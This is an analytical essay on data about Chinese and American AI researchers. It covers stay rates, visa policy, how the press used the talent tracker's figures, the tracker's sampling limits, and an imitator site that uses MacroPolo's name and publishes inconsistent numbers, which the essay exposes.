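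Data on all sciences show a similar pattern. According to the Quincy Institute, 83% of Chinese science and engineering PhDs who graduated in 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023. That looks like a decline from the 85% to 95% that Quincy gives as the normal range before then. But Burke reports that 83% of those who graduated in 2011–13 were still in the country five years after their degrees, so the decline may have happened before the restrictions began.

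Quincy also cites Stanford research that found departures of China-born scientists rose by about 75% after 2018, with two-thirds going to China. Departures can rise this much while the stay rate remains high. If 2% of a group used to leave each year and 3.5% do now, departures have risen by 75%, yet about four in five will still be there after six years. Quincy lists 19 scientists who left for China in 2024 and 2025, nearly all from the United States, but describes only one as working on AI. More may be following, since *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back.

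A study published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026 seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of 87, but its sample cannot show how many Chinese researchers stay in the United States. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70% ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States went back. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a retention problem. But people who write papers for a Chinese company are bound to be mostly in China, and Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford had almost no chance of being included. Sheehan and Zhuang could measure retention because they started with people in America and counted who left.

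### Did the restrictions keep researchers in China?

Stay rates can remain high even if the United States attracts fewer Chinese researchers, because the rates leave out people who never came. Suppose that 50 of every 100 Chinese graduates go to the United States and 45 settle there. If some years later only 30 go and 27 settle, the stay rate is still 90%, but the share of graduates who settle in the United States has fallen by two-fifths. Sheehan and Zhuang think that something like this is happening, and the twelve-point rise in China's retention rate between 2022 and 2025 fits their view.

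The Carnegie Endowment named tighter visa rules as one likely cause of that rise and linked to Proclamation 10043. Refusals under the order can explain only a small part of the rise. The 12-point increase equals about 1,750 of the Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS 2025. If officials had kept refusing visas at the 2021 rate for five years, they would have turned away about 10,000 people across all of science and engineering. Nearly one in five of those people would have had to become NeurIPS authors in 2025 to account for the change. The order could be a major cause only if it deterred many more people than officials refused.

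The order also came rather late to explain the earlier rise in retention, between 2019 and 2022. A student it kept out in autumn 2020 would have been only about two years into a doctorate when papers were due for the 2022 conference. Most Chinese authors that year had probably decided where to study before the order existed. Threats of wider visa bans, which began in 2018, and pandemic border closures could have affected more of them. Indian researchers also became more likely to work in India over the same three years, though no such order applied to them.

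A better test would compare graduates of the universities under export controls with graduates of other Chinese universities. If the order itself kept people in China, the share going to America after 2020 should have fallen much more among graduates of the controlled universities. The tracker's makers already have the undergraduate records for this comparison. It would still miss the order's effect on students from other universities who wrongly thought it covered them, and Burke found considerable confusion in China about the order's scope.

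Johnston and Zegart's Hoover study found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers they could trace, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. China can evidently train people to build leading models without sending them abroad. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, takes this to mean that visa curbs and export controls alone can't close America's talent gap with China. Foreign experience still seems to matter, though, since only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had careers entirely in China, a much lower share than in the whole group. The study can't show how many of the 145 would have gone abroad if it had been easier.

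### Student visas in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or "studying in critical fields". He defined neither term. Guerra estimated that a narrow reading of "critical fields", limited to subjects like missile design and cryptography, would affect at most about 2,000 graduate students, while a reading that included all 18 technologies on the White House's critical list would affect more than 100,000 students. AI is on that list, so the broader reading would cover practically every Chinese doctoral student the tracker might one day count.

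Three months later Trump said that he would admit 600,000 Chinese students, about twice the number then in the country. He argued that weaker colleges would fail without them. *What to Know as Trump Goes Back and Forth on Chinese Students* (Jeyaretnam, 2025) reported that this angered many of his supporters. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that the students would take places from Americans, and the commentator Steve Bannon wanted every foreign graduate to leave immediately. Neither objection was mainly about espionage, and Bannon's proposal would end the high stay rates that the case for openness depends on.

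Within days of Trump's remark, his administration proposed the four-year limit on international students' stays. It had proposed the same rule in 2020, but Biden withdrew it. Burke noted at the time that the government expected more than 300,000 extension applications in a typical year, and that the agency responsible already took five and a half months to process one. The final version came out in July 2026 (Reuters, *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists*, 2026). The administration said the rule would combat visa fraud and protect national security, while legal experts condemned it (Quaggin, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, 2026). On 14 September a federal judge suspended the rule until the court rules further (University at Buffalo, *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*), so for now students can stay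 for as long as their studies last.

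## How did the press use the figures, and how far can they be trusted?

The first news stories about MacroPolo's data were about researchers leaving China, and seven years later they were about China overtaking the United States. Much of that change is real, but the headlines also used different measures, so they don't form a single series.

### From brain drain to overtaking

In 2019 MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* covered MacroPolo's ten-year study of NeurIPS. The problem was "brain drain". Roughly three-quarters of the China-educated authors worked outside China, 85% of them in the United States. The article mentioned that the number of Chinese authors had grown tenfold, but not how many worked in China. Although China was losing most of its researchers, it was also building up a large group at home. MacroPolo had estimated that a third of the 955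 Chinese-born authors at the 2018 conference, about 315 people, were at Chinese institutions, three times the number of China-educated authors anywhere in the world in 2009.

By March 2024, press coverage had come to emphasize Chinese strength. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, a reprint of a New York Times article, bases its claim on where researchers took their first degrees. China educated almost half of the top-tier group and the United States 18%. The share working in the United States, 42%, appears only in the last sentence, and the share working in China, 28%, doesn't appear at all, so readers couldn't learn that the United States still employed 50% more of these researchers than China did.

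The same month, MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) reported that China accounted for just over a quarter of the world's top AI experts. Both articles were right, because the second used MacroPolo's "most elite" group, in which China had 26% and the United States 28%. But when it covered where experts work, it switched to the larger top-tier group without saying so, and reported that the American share had dropped from almost three-fifths to two-fifths. Among the most elite, the share dropped from 65% to 57%, about half as much.

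Both articles also quoted MacroPolo staff who linked the rise in Chinese researchers to some 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes that China had added since 2018. The timing doesn't fit, because a student who began a four-year degree in 2018 finished in the summer of 2022, too late to have much effect on that year's conference. The new programmes might help explain the 2025 figures.

The 2022 data also supported an opposite headline. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reported that Chinese graduates slightly outnumbered American ones in the US AI workforce. The New York Times covered the same theme in November 2025, according to a CSET notice that repeats the newspaper's headline, *In the A.I. Race, Chinese Talent Still Drives American Research* (2025).

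In September 2026 the headlines turned to where AI researchers work. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) opened by saying that Silicon Valley's pull on Chinese researchers was "fading fast". The figures partly support that claim. The proportion of China-educated researchers who work abroad fell from 43% to 31% in three years, but their share of the American workforce rose by four points, as Stan reported under a similar headline.

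Two weeks later, the New York Times article in The Straits Times covered China's trouble recruiting foreigners. It led with a 30-to-1 ratio that covers only Chinese and American researchers, so the small number of people in China with any foreign first degree would have supported the headline better. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), which relied on another newspaper's account of the study, left out that the ratio had been 46 to 1 in 2022, so its readers could not see that the imbalance had narrowed.

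Damien Ma's Washington Post article that November changed more in the retelling. He urged Washington to withdraw Proclamation 10043, arguing that American progress in AI relies heavily on Chinese talent. 凤凰网 summarised the article under a headline to the effect that 60% of the world's AI elite and all the strongest papers come from China. The only paper the summary cites as evidence is the one on the neural network design ResNet, which Nature found to be the most cited study of the century. That paper came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, which counts as American under the tracker's headquarters rule.

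### First degrees and nationality

Brookings argues that the tracker undercounts Chinese talent because of Chinese students who take their first degrees in the United States. Chinese undergraduates in the country have outnumbered Chinese graduate students since 2014, and computer science is among the undergraduates' most popular subjects. During the years the tracker covers, those who started in 2014 were reaching the age at which people publish at NeurIPS. The undercount has therefore probably grown, and the number of Chinese researchers may have risen faster than the tracker shows.

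An error of this kind can't overturn a lead of 47% to 18%, but it matters where the margin is small, as among the most elite researchers in 2022. If one in 28 of those with American first degrees had grown up in China, the two countries would have tied. The error also affects the 30-to-1 ratio. Someone who grew up in Shanghai, went to college in Boston and then took a job in Beijing counts as an American who moved to China, so some of the few "Americans" there may be Chinese people who went home.

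In the notes to its 2019 study, MacroPolo acknowledged that its proxies for origin were imperfect, and it used the location of an author's high school where it could find one. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe the first degree as "a rough proxy". Neither source estimates the error, though checking high schools for a few hundred authors would provide an estimate.

### One conference, and only published work

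In its 2019 notes, MacroPolo admitted that a single conference is "necessarily incomplete" as a gauge of a country's talent. It promised to add other measures, such as citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests, but the tracker stayed with NeurIPS. MacroPolo defended the choice in 2023 by arguing that researchers who publish at such a selective conference are the most likely to make breakthroughs and find new commercial uses. Ma and Yang, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, add that using the same conference each time makes the years comparable, and that no other study has followed elite AI talent continuously over the past six years. These are good reasons to trust the direction of the trend, but they don't show that NeurIPS authors are typical of the best people in AI.

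The years are also less comparable than they look, because the conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Unless the field grew as fast, the later figures include people whose papers would have been rejected before, and China's rise might partly reflect lower standards for acceptance. The figures for the most elite group count against this explanation, at least up to 2022. According to Brookings, China's share of that group rose from 10% to 26%, faster than its share of the top tier as a whole.

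Which country leads depends heavily on how selective the group is. According to 凤凰网, the research data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a Chinese lead of more than three to one. Among the 2025 NeurIPS authors, China's lead is only about 1.2 to one. The United States was far ahead among the most elite researchers in 2022, the most recent year with figures for that group.

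Conference data also miss people whose employers keep their research secret, which is a serious gap now that companies build the leading models. In the tracker, Chinese graduates made up 38% of top-tier researchers at American institutions in 2022. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, while according to a leaked list, half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The definitions differ somewhat, but the tracker's figure seems far too high for OpenAI and too low for Meta's laboratory.

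Secrecy could also distort the trend. If American companies publish less as their research becomes more valuable, the tracker's share of researchers working in the United States will fall even if nobody leaves the country. The Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek did not have to choose a conference because it started with the researchers named on the company's own papers, but that approach works only for companies that publish their methods and name their researchers.

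### Who is in the sample

The oldest figures have the largest margins of error. MacroPolo gave a margin of 7.8 percentage points for its sample of 69 authors from the 2018 conference. That margin is appropriate for its estimate of how many of the 69 were Chinese-born. The margin is closer to 12 points for the finding that 59% of the Chinese-born authors were at American institutions, which is based on only about 60 people. MacroPolo gave a margin of 22 points for its estimate, based on 14 people, that 78% of those who went to graduate school in America stayed.

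Carnegie's 2025 sample is so large that random error is below one point, but a large sample can still be biased if the people in it differ from those left out. Carnegie traced authors with full career histories on OpenReview, and if Chinese authors fill in their profiles more completely than others do, the sample contains too many of them.

A separate count by The Economist gives some reason to worry about this. It put the share of 2025 authors who started out in China at 51%, according to 凤凰网, six points below Carnegie's 57%. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* rounds it to half. If The Economist is right about origins and Carnegie is right about where each group works, the share working in China drops from 41% to about 37%, and the share working in the United States rises from 34% to 35% or 36%. That leaves the two countries almost level, though this is only a rough test because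 The Economist may have defined its group differently. The claim that China has overtaken the United States is therefore much less secure than the claim that it has caught up. Even 37% would be more than three times China's share in 2019.

### Falling shares, growing totals

Multiplying the American workplace share by the number of papers NeurIPS accepted gives a rough index of the American group's output. The index was about 800 in 2019 (59% of 1,428), 1,100 in 2022 (42% of 2,671) and 2,000 in 2025 (34% of 5,823). It more than doubled over the period, even though the American share fell by 25 percentage points.

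The same calculation for China gives about 150, 750 and 2,360. China's figure rose from less than a fifth of the American figure to somewhat above it, and the American group did not have to shrink for that to happen.

The index counts papers rather than people, and assumes each paper's authors are spread across countries in the same proportions as the whole sample. Some of the growth also comes from the conference, which now has room for many more authors. The index therefore can't show that the United States gained researchers at any particular rate.

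### Arrivals in the AI Index

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, gives a gloomier picture of American recruitment. Fortune (2026) reported the Index's finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017. Costa Oliveira's newspaper column, *How anti-immigration policy could cost the US its AI leadership*, cites the Index for an 80% fall in the past year alone. Together the two figures imply that arrivals fell by 45% between 2017 and the year before last.

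The Index measures how many people move in a year, whereas the tracker measures how many are in a country, so a collapse in arrivals takes time to affect the tracker's figures. If a country has 1,000 foreign researchers, with 100 arriving and 50 leaving each year, an 89% fall in arrivals, to 11, would shrink the group by 39 people in the first year, or about 4%. Carnegie's 2025 data are also too early to reflect recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding, as IANS cautioned. The two sources are therefore compatible, and if the fall in arrivals lasts, later NeurIPS data should show it.

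Costa Oliveira writes that the United States still hosts more talent than any other country, while Carnegie puts China first. The Index covers a different population, so the two claims don't directly contradict each other. The column also credits Stanford, MacroPolo and CSET with identifying reasons for the decline, including living costs and layoffs. The tracker has no data on motives, so reasons of that kind can't have come from it.

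### The site using MacroPolo's name

Since 2026, anyone checking the tracker has first had to find the real one. An April 2025 copy of *The Talent*, an older MacroPolo page on archivemacropolo.org about Chinese AI researchers, carries the think tank's farewell notice that "no new work will be published henceforth on this site".

A copy from May 2026 shows a new article at the same address. *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers* is dated 9 June 2020, the day the tracker came out, and credited to Joy Dantong Ma, Matt Sheehan and Remco Zwetsloot. But it reports data from NeurIPS 2024, a conference held more than four years after that date. MacroPolo's real essay from that day has a similar title but different numbers. It examined what would happen if the government cancelled various groups' visas, while the rewritten article ends with a list of recommendations,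 including automatic work authorisation for people with STEM doctorates.

By June 2026 the site also had *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled version 3.0. Three months later, Carnegie used the same version number for its own edition, an unrelated dataset. The table compares the site's figures with the genuine series.

| | Successor site | MacroPolo, 2019 | MacroPolo, 2022 | Carnegie, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
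| First degree in China | 38% | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 24% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| China's retention rate | 11% | 34% | 57% (Carnegie's figure) | 69% |

Arithmetic rules out the site's retention rate. If 38% of top researchers come from China and 11% of those stay, only about 4% of all top researchers are Chinese graduates working in China. MacroPolo put China's workplace share at 28% in 2022, and Carnegie put it at 41% in 2025. For the site to be right, China would have had to lose most of its leading researchers after 2022 and regain them within a year or so. Carnegie's figures are consistent with each other, since multiplying the 57% who come from China by the 69% of those who stay gives 39%, close to the published 41%.

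The site's 59% and 11% match MacroPolo's actual 2019 workplace shares for the United States and China, so the 11% may be an old workplace share with the wrong label. However, the site's 2019 retention rate, 16%, matches no figure in the original.

Its description of the sample is also inconsistent. The site lists 9,087 accepted papers from three conferences and says it identified all their authors, but counts only 4,622 people, about one author for every two papers. NeurIPS 2025 had more than four authors per paper. Elsewhere the site says the same 4,622 people came from NeurIPS 2024 only.

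The pages also contradict one another. *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing* (2024), which reuses the title of a genuine MacroPolo study, says that 72% of China-educated researchers now work in the United States, and also that 72% of those who leave China work there. Both can be true only if no one stays in China. The home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, said in a copy from 16 November 2026 that 47% of top researchers trained in China, while the tracker page gives 38%. The home page also calls the site an independent research platform and claims citations by the New York Times, MIT Technology Review and Brookings. All three did cite MacroPolo, but for the original research.

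A sample of 4,622 or a Chinese retention rate of 11% is a reliable sign that a text used this site. The 72% figure is harder to spot, and it is more tempting to quote because it exaggerates American dependence on Chinese talent. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, 56% of China-educated researchers were in the United States. By 2025, 69% of them were working in China, so at most 31% could have been in the United States.
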